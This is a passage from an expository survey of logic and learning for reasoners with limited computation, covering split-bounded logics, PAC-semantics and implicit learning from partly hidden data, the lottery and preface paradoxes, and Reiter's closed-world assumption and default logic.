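| 1 | 87.3% | 84.9% | 37.7% | 69.8% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 85.0% | 39.1% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 87.8% | 85.0% | 39.1% | 70.0% |

The first split made a large difference, the second very little and the third none. On the board with 99 mines, allowing the third split raised the average time per game from 0.64 to 4.94 seconds. The deductions are sound, so the program could lose only by guessing wrongly. The third split didn't help, which suggests that most of the remaining guesses came from missing information about the mines rather than too little computation.

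These results support the hypothesis for two games with simple, regular rules. They don't show how many splits a medical diagnosis or a contract dispute would need.

The running time is polynomial for any fixed level k, but Chen and colleagues later showed that when k is part of the input, deciding whether a statement follows with at most k nested splits is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains coNP, and computer scientists believe it is larger. Deciding whether the statement follows at all is only in coNP for statements of this kind, so limiting the number of splits can make the task harder. This is because a reasoner with few splits must use them in the best order, as in the example with f and g, while one with unlimited splits can use them in any order. Chen and colleagues also showed that k probably can't be removed from the exponent of n in the running time. The method is therefore most useful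 when one or two splits are enough, and an ordinary theorem prover may work better for problems that need many.

### Counting assumptions

In *Depth-Bounded Logic for Realistic Agents*, D'Agostino (2013) arrived at a similar measure by asking what information a reasoner actually has. Some inferences use only information the reasoner already holds. Others use "virtual information", which the reasoner assumes for the sake of argument and later withdraws. Inferences of the first kind have depth 0. For example, take these six premises:

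- p or q
- not p
- if q then r
- if q then s
- if not t, then not both r and s
- not both t and u

The first two give q, which gives r and s. These rule out "not t", so t is true and u is false. The chain has several steps, but none requires an assumption.

To go deeper, the reasoner assumes that a statement is either true or false and considers both cases. The depth of an argument is the number of times it nests this rule, so deriving p from {p or q, p or not-q} has depth 1. Depth-0 rules work directly on sentences with "and", "or", "if" and "not", without first converting them to clauses. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay's *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* describes the resulting hierarchy, in which reasoning is tractable at each fixed depth and approaches classical logic as the depth grows. *Introducing k-lingo* proposes the same limit for clingo, a widely used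 solver for rule-based programs, and *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) extends it to degrees of belief.

Another way to avoid omniscience is to weaken the logic until drawing every consequence becomes feasible. D'Agostino discusses one such logic, published in 1995, that doesn't allow the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B. An agent using it could not work out that Ann is at the concert. Reasoning in the full language of that logic also remains as hard as in classical logic, so the weakening doesn't solve the problem. Limiting depth seems preferable, since it keeps the easy inferences and restricts only the nested ones.

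Logical empiricists such as Carl Hempel held that a deduction never goes beyond the information in its premises. D'Agostino objects that the solution of an expert-level Sudoku follows from the clues but still tells the solver something new. On his account, depth-0 inferences add no information, while deeper ones require the reasoner to go temporarily beyond the information it has.

### Searching only nearby memory

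Running time also depends on how much of the knowledge base a reasoner searches. LIMBO can ignore clauses unconnected to the query, which made it considerably faster at Minesweeper but helped little in Sudoku, where rules link every cell to many others.

Crawford and Kuipers (1990), in *ALL*, built access-limited logic on this idea. It stores knowledge as a network of objects and relations, and the reasoner can reach a fact only by following links from an object it has already reached. To find John's aunts, it may look up John's parents and then their sisters, but it may not start by listing everyone who has a sister. The network is also divided into partitions, and a query can use only the rules in its own partition, though it can look up facts stored elsewhere. A query then takes time polynomial in the size of the part it can reach, however large the rest of the knowledge base is.

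Such a reasoner misses consequences whose proofs cross partitions. Suppose it has stored C and the rules "if C then B" and "if B then A", with the two rules in different partitions. If someone asks about A, the reasoner looks for B, doesn't find it stored, and fails. If someone asks about B first, the reasoner derives B and stores it, and can then derive A. Crawford and Kuipers proved that for every consequence of the knowledge base, there is a series of preliminary questions after which the reasoner will find it. They called this property Socratic completeness.

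They illustrated it with a puzzle about a bank. Brown, Jones and Smith are its cashier, manager and teller, in some order. The teller is an only child and earns the least. Smith, who married Brown's sister, earns more than the manager. At first their program, Algernon, couldn't say who held which job. It could after they had asked it three questions:

1. If Smith were the manager, how could he earn more than the manager?
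2. If Smith were the teller, how could he earn more than the manager?
3. If Brown were the teller, how could he have a sister?

Smith must therefore be the cashier, Brown the manager and Jones the teller.

At a workshop in 1989, Rich Thomason asked what good Socratic completeness is when Socrates is dead. Crawford and Kuipers accepted that the difficulty had moved from answering questions to choosing them, but replied that no method can remove it from a language as expressive as first-order logic. Their division at least lets a computer answer each question quickly, and it guarantees that suitable questions exist. The reply is fair, but the guarantee is narrower than the bank example suggests. The proof covers a version of the logic without negation, while the three questions about the bank work by assuming something and deriving a contradiction. No one had shown, either, that a large body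 of everyday knowledge divides naturally into partitions.

### "Not found" does not mean "false"

People can draw a false conclusion from an unfinished search, as the shopper who tried only five coupon combinations did. At level 0 the reasoner doesn't derive p from {p or q, p or not-q}, although these premises entail it. So failing to derive a statement at level 0 doesn't show that it is false or that the premises don't entail it.

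Schwering's soundness theorem excludes queries about what the reasoner does not believe, because the reasoner can fail to believe a statement at level 0 even though every knowledge base entails it. In LIMBO's logic, for example, the reasoner recognises at level 0 that x either equals 5 or doesn't. Adding a superfluous double negation to the second half means the reasoner needs a split to recognise this, so it does not believe the statement at level 0.

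A reasoner needs positive evidence to establish that the knowledge base leaves a question open. Schwering's logic includes a second operator for this purpose, which assigns values to a limited number of unknowns and then applies a simple, cautious test for contradictions. Given only "Ann is at the museum or at the concert", the reasoner can suppose that she is not at the museum, infer that she is at the concert and find no conflict. This shows that the premise doesn't entail that she is at the museum. A reasoner with both operators can answer that a statement follows, that it does not follow, or that the search ended without settling the matter.

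A failed search can justify a negative conclusion, but only with a further premise. Moore gave the example of someone who reasons, "If I had an older brother, I would know about it. I don't know of one, so I don't have one." Klassen and colleagues suggest that the first sentence means that a brother would be obvious. If so, a moment's thought is enough to rule one out. The factors of a large number are not obvious, so failing to find any after a brief search does not show that the number is prime.

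At a low level, the reasoner can also miss a contradiction. The clauses "p or q", "p or not-q", "not-p or q" and "not-p or not-q" can't all be true, but at level 0 the reasoner doesn't notice. At level 1 both branches end in contradiction, so it believes every statement. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their logic. With inconsistent premises, more thinking can make such a reasoner's beliefs worse. Some theories of belief avoid this by dividing memory into parts.

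### How much reasoning to require

Every level in all these methods is sound, so the choice of cut-off affects how many questions go unanswered, not whether the answers are correct. This partly answers the objection that any cut-off, such as stopping after two splits instead of three, is arbitrary. The reasoner also needn't fix a level in advance. LIMBO started with the level that needed the least computation and moved up only when it had to. Chen and colleagues add that a level is easier to understand and explain than a time limit, since a conclusion found within ten seconds on one computer may take longer on another.

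The objection is stronger against using levels to measure difficulty. The double negation above raises a statement's level without making it noticeably harder for a person. A chain of a thousand propagation steps stays at level 0, though few people could follow it in their heads. Klassen and colleagues note that their logic still needs to be compared with human performance.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak defended the broader idea of a cut-off in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). D'Agostino quotes his remark that "cognition, computation and information have costs". On this view, an agent with limited time and memory can be rational without perfect deductive ability. Someone with beliefs about 100 independent yes-or-no questions would need a truth table of about 10³⁰ rows to check them for consistency. At a billion rows per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. If people can be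 obliged to do only what is possible for them, nobody is obliged to draw every consequence of their beliefs.

Defenders of the traditional standard can reply that an ideal may be useful even if nobody reaches it, just as perfect accuracy is useful for judging measuring instruments. Solaki's *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (2021) reviews the arguments for keeping the traditional norms alongside experiments in which people miss consequences of what they know, and concludes in favour of norms that limited reasoners can meet. Hempel's remark that deduction makes us realise "to what we committed ourselves in accepting those premises" suggests a compromise. A person can be committed to a consequence without a duty to compute it. As with the bridge principles limited to known entailments, the duty begins once someone points the consequence out. This compromise keeps the traditional standard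 for what follows and accepts Cherniak's limit on what people must work out.

An agent that drew no inferences would hardly count as rational, so we still need to say which inferences a rational agent should be able to make. Cherniak thought this required a theory of how difficult different inferences are. *Rational beliefs real agents can have* (2016) proposes depth-bounded logic as the basis for standards that real agents can follow. We could then expect an agent to make every depth-0 inference that matters to its purposes, and deeper ones when the stakes justify the effort.

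Weighing the stakes takes effort too. The statistician Leonard Savage noted that the theory of rational choice requires a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He suspected that a theory that accounted for this cost would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. One difficulty is that deciding how long to think itself takes thought. Klassen and colleagues leave that decision to an unspecified separate mechanism. A fixed level avoids this regress, but the reasoner will sometimes stop one split short of an answer it needed.

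## Premises that are only probably true, and rules learned from partly hidden examples

The limited reasoners described above never draw a false conclusion from true premises. But many of the premises people rely on are only usually true, such as "trains run on time" and "birds fly". A valid argument from such premises can reach a false conclusion, although we can easily calculate a limit on how often this happens.

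### How errors add up

In 2000 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a standard of truth, known as PAC-semantics, for rules that a program has learned from examples. The name comes from the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory. The standard assumes that the situations an agent meets are drawn from a probability distribution D, which the agent need not know. A statement is (1−ε)-valid if it is true with probability at least 1−ε in a situation drawn from D. For example, if a train runs on 95 days out of 100, "the train runs today" is 0.95-valid.

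Ordinary deduction still works under this weaker standard, as Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, showed. Suppose that premises ψ₁, …, ψₖ entail φ, and that each ψᵢ is (1−εᵢ)-valid. The proof takes two lines:

1. In any situation where φ is false, at least one premise is false, since the premises entail φ.
2. So the probability that φ is false is at most the probability that some premise is false, which is at most ε₁ + … + εₖ.

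The last step uses the union bound, which means that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. The bound holds whether or not the premises fail independently. It also doesn't depend on the length of the proof, so a thousand-step derivation from two premises is as reliable as a one-step derivation from the same two, provided every step is valid.

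Without further knowledge of D, no better general bound exists. Suppose the premises can all be true together and none follows from the others. Then for each premise there is a situation in which it alone is false. Juba constructed a distribution that gives the situation where only ψᵢ is false probability εᵢ, and gives the remaining probability to a situation where every premise is true. Under this distribution no two premises fail together, so the probability that all of them are true is exactly 1 minus the sum of the εᵢ.

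The table gives the probability that all the premises are true when each is true 98% of the time. It shows how much that probability depends on the way failures coincide.

| Number of premises | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.364 | 0.98 |

If a conclusion follows logically from five premises that each have probability 0.98, its probability is at least 0.90. With fifty such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, though the conclusion may still be true even if a premise is false.

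Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, apply similar arithmetic to chains of reasoning. They calculate that if each of k steps goes wrong with the same probability ε, the chain succeeds with probability about e^(−kε), which falls exponentially with length. This corresponds to the table's middle column. They propose testing candidate steps on examples until each step is reliable enough for the planned length of the chain, and prove with the union bound that this works. To keep the total error below 10% over 50 steps, they reserve half of the total for mistakes in dividing up the problem and allow each step an error of 0.1%. By their formula, choosing among 100 candidates at each step with 95% confidence overall takes about 11,500 examples. The method also needs a way to check whether a step gave the right result on each example.

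### The lottery and the preface

In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who believes every statement that has a probability of at least 0.99 will therefore believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described this lottery paradox in 1961.

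In the lottery, each of the 1,000 beliefs has a 0.001 chance of being false. These chances add up to 1, so the sum bound guarantees nothing about the conclusion. The lottery is the limiting case of Juba's construction because exactly one belief is false in every draw.

The preface paradox has the same structure as the lottery paradox. An author believes every claim in a book but also believes that the book contains an error. If the book makes 300 claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the chances of error add up to 3, so they no longer guarantee any minimum probability that the whole book is correct. If the errors are independent, that probability is about 5%. The author is right to be confident of each claim while expecting a mistake somewhere. Unlike the claims that each lottery ticket will lose, the claims in the book could all be true.

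Both paradoxes depend on the rule that someone who accepts two statements should also accept their conjunction. This rule fails if accepting a statement means giving it a probability above some threshold. A valid argument from a single accepted premise still has an acceptable conclusion, because the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise. With two premises just above the threshold, the conclusion's probability can fall below it, and every further premise can lower that probability more.

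Giving up the rule has a drawback, since people constantly combine beliefs without tracking how doubtful each one is. One alternative is to keep the rule and say that people should believe only that a particular ticket will very probably lose, not that it will lose. This is plausible for lottery tickets but less so for the preface, because it would stop the author from believing the results of careful research. The philosopher Hartry Field drew a bridge principle from the probabilistic view: when premises obviously entail a conclusion, one's doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the sum of one's doubts about the premises. This seems the best option because it explains why a short argument from well-supported premises deserves confidence while a conjunction of 300 claims doesn't.

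### The weakest-link rule

*Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) proposes a different rule for language models. No conclusion may be rated more reliable than the least reliable claim it depends on. A separate program records the model's claims and gives each a reliability score between 0 and 1.

In their example, a model generates an argument that the programming language Python cannot run threads truly in parallel (0.95), so threads don't help with heavy computation (0.85), so all Python programs should use multiple processes instead (0.40). The last step is an overgeneralisation, since many programs spend their time waiting for data. The weakest-link rule gives the whole argument the score of its weakest step, 0.40. Averaging the three scores would give 0.73 and make the low score of the last step harder to see.

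The weakest-link rule comes from possibilistic logic, in which the certainty of "A and B" is the lower of the two certainties. Probabilities don't combine this way. If A and B each have a probability of 0.9 and never fail together, the probability that both are true is only 0.8. The weakest-link score of 0.9 is the highest value that probability could have, and the sum bound gives the lowest. For the fifty premises at 0.98, the weakest-link score is still 0.98, even though the probability that all of them are true could be zero.

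Even as a cap, it limits the probability that all the premises are true together, not the probability of the conclusion. "Ann is at the museum" may have a probability of 0.6, while "Ann is at the museum or at the concert", which follows from it, has one of 0.95. Gilda and Gilda also permit multiplying the scores when pieces of evidence are independent, which gives 0.81 for two premises at 0.9. They checked their program with 100 randomised tests, each on more than 100,000 generated cases. These tests show that the program follows its own rules, but not that claims scored 0.9 are true nine times out of ten. Some scores depend on ceilings, such as 0.35 for an untested conjecture, which Gilda and Gilda describe as defaults they have not calibrated against outcomes.

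### Reasoning from partly hidden examples

An agent can estimate probabilities like 0.98 from past cases. If its records included every relevant fact, it could count how often the statement in question was true, and if they included none, it would have to rely on its knowledge base alone. Most real records, such as databases with missing values, include some of the relevant facts but not all.

Juba models such records with a masking process, an idea from the computer scientist Loizos Michael. The process hides some of the values in each example and leaves the rest unchanged. Which values it hides may depend on the values themselves, as when high earners leave their salaries blank.

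A statement is witnessed in an example if evaluating it part by part on the visible values shows whether it is true or false. "And", "or" and "not" follow SQL's rules, with "unknown" for anything that isn't witnessed. So "A or not A" isn't witnessed when A is hidden, although it must be true.

For some kinds of statement, it is computationally intractable to check whether a statement is true however the hidden values are filled in, even though this might seem a more natural test for which statements to count. Juba proved that an efficient algorithm of this type needs a notion of witnessing that is quick to check. Otherwise, one could solve the hard checking problem by giving the algorithm the same partial example repeatedly.

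Juba illustrates the task with a visit to an aviary. The visitor knows that the birds there fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time, most of the birds seem not to eat fish. Combining the rules with this observation, the visitor can conclude that most of the birds can fly, although nobody has seen any of them fly and the rules alone don't settle how many do.

Written as clauses, the knowledge base is "penguin or flies" and "not penguin or eats fish", and the query is "flies". Each bird is one example. Juba's algorithm, DecidePAC, takes the examples one at a time:

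1. It puts the visible values into the knowledge base and the query, and simplifies both.
2. It searches for a short proof of the simplified query from the simplified knowledge base.
3. It counts a success if it finds a proof and a failure if it doesn't.

After the last example, the algorithm accepts the query if the share of successes is at least 1−ε. The table shows the results for three kinds of bird.

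| What the visitor sees | Knowledge base after simplification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bird does not eat fish | penguin or flies; not penguin | success |
| The bird eats fish | penguin or flies | failure |
| Nothing about its food | penguin or flies; not penguin or eats fish | failure |

A bird that eats fish may still fly, as gulls do, so a failure means only that the visitor can't prove the bird flies. Like the repaired SQL queries, the method is cautious and may miss some true conclusions.

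### What the theorem guarantees

Juba's main theorem has three parameters. The share of errors one will tolerate is ε, the margin around it is γ, and the risk of an unrepresentative sample is δ. The algorithm needs

m = (1/2γ²) ln(1/δ)

examples, drawn independently from the same distribution. With probability at least 1−δ, it then does the following:

- It rejects if "the knowledge base implies the query" is not (1−ε−γ)-valid.
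- It accepts if there are some further statements that are all witnessed true with probability at least 1−ε+γ, and that together with the knowledge base give a short proof of the query.

Suppose the visitor wants to know whether about 90% of the birds fly, with a margin of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence. Then ε = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so the visitor needs 922 examples and can allow up to 92 failures. The visitor will almost certainly reject the claim if the rules and the truth agree that a bird flies in fewer than 85% of cases, and will almost certainly accept it if at least 95% of the birds visibly eat no fish. Between these levels, neither result is guaranteed.

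Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed, to about 3,700. The number of attributes and the size of the knowledge base don't affect this number, though they do affect how long each proof search takes. Dividing δ by 1,000 is enough to be 99% sure of the answers to 1,000 queries fixed in advance, and it raises the number of examples only from 922 to about 2,300.

The first half of the theorem holds because the proofs are sound. If the knowledge base is true and the query false in some real situation, no valid proof can derive the query from the knowledge base and the visible values, because those values are also correct. Every such situation therefore counts as a failure, whatever the masking process hides. Only an unlucky sample can make the success rate too high by more than the margin.

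For the second half, suppose the proof needs the statement "this bird does not eat fish". Whenever the visitor can see that it is true, simplification replaces it with "true", leaving a proof from the knowledge base alone. This proof must be no harder to find than the original, and Juba checked that this holds for several standard proof methods that limit the proof's size or memory. As with split levels, these limits make the search fast but prevent it from proving some consequences.

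The guarantee concerns the statement "if the knowledge base is true, so is the query". If the two rules about birds together fail for up to 2% of the birds, the sum bound applies again, and accepting the query would support a figure of 83% rather than 85%.

### Answering without writing down the rule

The visitor relied on the rule that birds in this aviary don't eat fish, but the algorithm never formulated it. Juba calls this implicit learning. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm will accept whenever a suitable rule exists, without having to find the rule.

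Juba's algorithm avoids a known obstacle to learning rules because it outputs only an answer to the query, not a rule. Real rules usually have exceptions, so an algorithm that must output a rule has to look for the one that fits best, even if none fits perfectly. This is called agnostic learning, and it is hard even for simple rules. In 1994 Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie showed that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions, such as "small and grey and furry", would also yield an efficient way to learn any rule in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of conjunctions joined by "or". Juba describes learning such rules as the central open problem of computational learning theory, and later evidence suggests that it is intractable.

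Implicit learning also reduces the problem of accumulating errors. Suppose an argument needs fifty learned rules, each true 98% of the time. A program that learned the rules separately and then combined them could guarantee nothing about the conclusion, because the 2% error rates could add up to 100%. Juba's algorithm measures how often the whole argument succeeds on the examples. That rate may be close to 98% if the rules tend to fail on the same examples and the relevant values are visible. If the rules fail on different examples, the rate will be low and the algorithm will reject the argument.

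This approach gives the user no rule to inspect or reuse, and each new query requires another pass through the examples. Other approaches, such as Markov logic networks, model the full distribution of the data. They can answer more kinds of question, but building the model generally takes more data and computation than answering one query.

Roni Khardon and Dan Roth had already found, in *Learning to Reason* (1997), that learning and reasoning can be easier when done together. They combined a reasoning task that is intractable by itself with a learning task that nobody knew how to do efficiently, and got a system that efficiently answered queries directly from examples. They deliberately avoided theorem proving, but Juba brought it back, which lets the user add explicit background knowledge, such as the two rules about birds. Khardon and Roth's later work on partial information handled only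 clauses of limited length, and their method didn't allow learned rules to have exceptions.

Such rules matter in planning. A planning program typically assumes that nothing changes unless some action changes it, so a parked car stays where its owner left it. Because cars do get towed and stolen, Juba suggests treating this assumption as (1−ε)-valid, which allows for exceptions without listing them, whereas default reasoning drops the assumption in cases known to be exceptions.

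### Rules about every individual

The aviary example concerns one bird at a time. Belle and Juba (2019), in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, extended the method to rules about all individuals, even when there are infinitely many. In the extended method, each example is a partial view of a whole world of individuals and the relations between them.

Even when a rule covers infinitely many individuals, a program needs to check it on only a finite number, as in Schwering's logic. These are the individuals that the knowledge base or the query mentions, plus as many others as the largest number of variables in any rule. The others stand for all the individuals not mentioned. Suppose the knowledge base states that everyone is a graduate student or a professor, and that everyone except Charles is a graduate student. To decide whether Logan is a graduate student, the program needs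 to consider only Charles, Logan and one arbitrary other person.

Belle and Juba's algorithm estimates how valid the query is instead of comparing it with a threshold. With (1/2γ²) ln(2/δ) examples, or 1,060 for the margin and confidence used above, the estimate will be at most γ above the true validity and at most γ below the rate at which suitable rules are witnessed. Belle and Juba use the split levels of Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque to keep the proof search fast.

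This version answers only queries about named individuals. A query such as "all squirrels are grey" is harder, because no finite set of observations can show that it is true of an infinite domain. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) instead accepts a general rule if the examples contain no visible counterexample. For example, suppose the knowledge base states that squirrels live in trees and that squirrels eat nuts. Every tree-dweller in the data is grey, but some nut-eaters are not. The algorithm adopts "all tree-dwellers are grey", combines it with the rule that squirrels live in trees, and proves that all squirrels are grey. Unlike implicit learning, this produces a proof that a person can read, with the learned premise marked as learned.

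The (1−ε)-validity of a general rule can be misleading, because the probability is over worlds, not individuals. "All squirrels are grey" is 0.9-valid if at least 90% of worlds contain no squirrel of another colour. If every world has 10,000 grey squirrels and one red one, the rule is 0-valid, although it is true of nearly every squirrel.

Seeing no counterexamples to a rule is weak evidence for it if the counterexamples are hidden. Suppose observers never see a squirrel's colour unless it is grey. Then the data could be identical whether they came from a distribution in which all squirrels are grey or one in which many are red, and no algorithm could tell the two apart. Ge and Juba therefore assume bounded concealment, which means that whenever a relevant rule is false in a world, the example shows a counterexample with probability at least η. They proved that learning general rules requires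 some condition of this kind.

The smaller η is, the more examples it takes to test a single rule. Suppose η is one in five and the rule is false in more than 5% of worlds. More than 1% of examples will show a counterexample, so the chance of seeing none in 461 examples is below 1%. If everything were visible, 93 examples would be enough. The algorithm needs more examples than this because it searches many possible rules and has to avoid accepting a bad one by luck.

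Its completeness guarantee covers only proofs whose extra premises are perfectly valid, since one visible counterexample excludes a rule. Ge and Juba note that one could tolerate a few counterexamples, but the error bound would then generally grow with the number of learned rules. The problem of the fifty premises returns once the rules are explicit, and Ge and Juba leave open whether a tighter guarantee is possible.

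### Noisy measurements and averages

Visible values can also be inexact. In *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic*, Rader, Mocanu and colleagues (2021) replace each visible value with an interval that contains it, and each hidden value with an unbounded interval. Their example is a fitness watch that calculates stress as the heart rate minus 5 × (blood oxygen − 90) and warns the wearer if the result is above 50. The knowledge base states that blood oxygen lies between 90% and 100%.

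With a heart rate of 92 and blood oxygen of 99%, the stress level is 47, so the reading counts as a failure. A reading with no oxygen value can still count as a success if the heart rate is above 100, because the stress level is then above 50 at any permitted oxygen level. Two of the three readings in the example prove that stress is high, which is enough when the watch tolerates 40% errors. However, three readings are far too few for the theorem to give much confidence.

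Rader and colleagues also wrote the first working implementation of the implicit method and compared it with IncaLP, a program that learns an explicit model. Both programs had to optimise a quantity under constraints learned from examples. The implicit method was much faster, and its advantage grew with problem size. On a problem about minimising pollution, IncaLP failed to find any model in 25% of runs with a little noise, in 59% with more noise, and in 68% when 1% of the examples had the wrong label. When it found a model in these tests, its estimate was usually closer to the true minimum of 32.15, but nearly always below it and therefore unattainable. The implicit method gave higher estimates that were always attainable. These results are encouraging, but they come from small benchmark problems with at most six variables.

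*Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (Ge, Juba and colleagues, 2026) extends implicit learning to queries about averages and probabilities. In its example, a laboratory advances a drug to the second stage of testing only if it shrinks tumours in more than 80% of cases. Drug A works in 30% of cases, but the imaging equipment hides 20% of the results at random. Visible successes therefore make up 24% of all cases, so even if every hidden result were a success, the drug would have worked in only 44%. After allowing for sampling error, the laboratory can conclude that drug A will not advance, without guessing any hidden results.

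To refute a claim, the method adds it to the known constraints and looks for a weighted combination of them that would be at least 0 if they all held, but equals −1. Finding one shows that no probability distribution satisfies all the constraints. The method must follow the same individuals through every example. Otherwise, in a lottery, a program could look at a different ticket in each draw, might pick the winner every time, and would then greatly overestimate a ticket's chances. Ge and colleagues give a polynomial time bound for proofs of a fixed complexity, but they don't claim that the method already scales to large problems in practice.

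### Where the guarantee ends

All these results assume that the agent will face situations from the same distribution as its examples. What the visitor learned in one aviary doesn't apply in another where half the birds are penguins. An agent can also change the distribution by acting on what it has learned. If a bank finds that applicants in a certain profession repay their loans and starts to favour them, more applicants may claim to belong to that profession, and the old repayment rate may no longer apply. A further difficulty arises when none of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment.

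Even when the distribution stays the same, the guarantee is an average over it. "This bird flies" may be true of 95% of the birds in an aviary, but it is false of every penguin. A visitor who has just seen a bird swim underwater should not rely on the 95%, because that figure is for all the birds. To get a figure for swimming birds, the visitor would need enough examples of them.

Both methods also need the relevant facts to be visible often enough, but they fail differently when those facts are hidden. If the visitor to the aviary rarely sees what the birds eat, Juba's algorithm finds few proofs and rejects the query. It loses a useful conclusion but doesn't accept a false one, so the user only has to remember that a rejection isn't evidence against the query. Ge and Juba's algorithm for general rules treats the absence of counterexamples as evidence, so it can accept a rule that is often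 false if the counterexamples are hidden. Its user has to know something about how the data came to be incomplete, which the data themselves may not reveal.

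## Default reasoning and how often it errs

When premises are few, they may entail very little, so people usually add assumptions. They assume that a flight missing from the timetable does not exist, and that an unfamiliar bird can fly. These assumptions rely on defaults, which are rules that normally hold but give way to known exceptions. Default reasoning is therefore not monotonic, because learning of an exception can overturn an earlier conclusion.

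### The closed-world assumption

The simplest default is the closed-world assumption, which the travel agent used to conclude that there were no direct flights from Oshkosh to Minsk. Reiter formalized it in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). The reasoner adds the negation of every basic statement that the knowledge base does not entail, then reasons classically from the enlarged set.

In one of Reiter's examples, a database records who teaches whom among four teachers and three students, storing four of the twelve possible pairs. If someone asks who does not teach student B, a purely deductive program finds no answer, because no stored fact rules anyone out. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers the database does not pair with B.

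Storing the other eight facts would make the assumption unnecessary here. For an airline this is impractical, because far more pairs of cities lack a direct flight than have one. But the assumption is unreliable when the database has gaps. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* considers the case where nobody has found out whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago. Under the assumption, one would conclude that there is no such flight, even though nobody knows.

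The assumption can also make a consistent knowledge base contradictory. Suppose again the only stored statement is that Ann is at the museum or the concert.

1. The knowledge base does not entail that she is at the museum, so the reasoner adds that she is not.
2. It does not entail that she is at the concert, so the reasoner adds that she is not there either.
3. The two additions contradict the stored statement.

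Reiter showed that this cannot happen if the knowledge base is consistent and consists of Horn clauses, which are clauses with at most one unnegated literal. "If Tweety is a penguin, Tweety is a bird" is a Horn clause because it amounts to "not penguin or bird", whereas "museum or concert" has two unnegated literals and so is not. Many practical databases contain only Horn clauses, but they cannot express the kind of "or" statement that Moore valued.

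A later, more cautious version of the assumption leaves a statement undecided if it is one of the alternatives in an "or" that the knowledge base has not settled. Under this version, "Ann is at the zoo" still counts as false, while the museum and the concert remain possible. This removes the contradiction, but the conclusion about the zoo may still be wrong.

### Default rules and rival conclusions

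Reiter described the general pattern of default reasoning as "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...". For example, a travel program may assume that a customer lives in Palo Alto if it can neither find nor derive the customer's home city from its knowledge base. If the knowledge base has no address for the customer but states that people live in the city where their employer is located, and gives the employer's location, the program can derive the home city and must not use the default.

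Such rules are useful mainly because most generalisations have exceptions. "All birds fly" contradicts what we know about penguins. Listing the exceptions, as in "All birds except penguins, ostriches and so on fly", removes the contradiction but makes the rule hard to use. To conclude that Tweety flies, a reasoner would first have to prove that Tweety is not one of the exceptions, although it may know only that Tweety is a bird.

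In 1980 Reiter turned the pattern into a formal system called default logic. A default rule has a condition that the reasoner must have derived, an assumption that must be consistent with its beliefs, and a conclusion that it may then add. In the rule about birds, the condition is that Tweety is a bird, and both the assumption and the conclusion are that Tweety flies. The reasoner starts from the known facts and applies rules until no more apply. Logicians call the resulting set of beliefs an extension.

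The order in which the reasoner applies the rules can change the result. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. There are two rules:

- Quakers are normally pacifists.
- Republicans are normally not pacifists.

A reasoner who starts with the rule about Quakers concludes that Nixon was a pacifist. The rule about Republicans then can't be applied, because its assumption contradicts what the reasoner believes. Starting with the rule about Republicans leads to the opposite conclusion in the same way. So there are two extensions, each consistent in itself, that contradict each other. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, and so has no opinion on whether Nixon was a pacifist. This resembles the policy of returning only certain answers, with extensions in place of completed databases. A credulous reasoner accepts anything that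 appears in at least one extension, and so can defend either view.

Some sets of rules have no extension. If a rule concludes "not A" on the assumption that A is consistent with everything known, applying it makes that assumption false. An extension always exists when every rule, like the one about birds, assumes only that its own conclusion is consistent with what is known.

A default reasoner with limited computation can reach wrong conclusions, whereas a deductive reasoner would only miss some answers. To apply a default, a reasoner must establish that no exception follows from what it knows, which an unfinished search does not do. If it takes two nested case distinctions to derive that Tweety is a penguin, a reasoner that stops after one will conclude that Tweety flies.

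Default logic gives no error rate, even with unlimited computation. The rule that birds fly by default works the same way whether 99% of birds fly or 51%. In *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) reviewed decades of research on such logics and concluded that ensuring they lead to correct inferences remains a challenge.

### Reading "normally" as a high probability

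To measure how often a default fails, we need a measurable meaning for "normally". The philosopher Ernest Adams proposed reading "A normally implies B" as the claim that P(B | A), the probability of B given A, is high. Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, use this reading, with "high" meaning at least 0.9 or so, to compare four systems of rules. Each system allows all the inferences of the one above it in the table, and more.

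| System | An inference it adds | Lower bound it gives the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| O | Male birds fly (0.8) and female birds fly (0.9), so birds fly | 0.8, the lowest premise |
| P | Birds fly (0.95) and birds build nests (0.95), so birds fly and build nests | 0.90, by the sum bound |
| Z | Birds fly (0.95), so male birds fly | 0.95, if a further condition holds |
| QC | Birds fly (0.95) and penguins do not, so birds that are penguins fly | 0.95, which is far too high |

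System O allows only steps whose conclusion is at least as probable as the least probable premise, so the weakest-link rule gives a correct lower bound for these steps. System P is O plus the step from "A normally implies B" and "A normally implies C" to "A normally implies B and C". Adams proved that P allows exactly the inferences for which the sum bound on error holds under every probability distribution.

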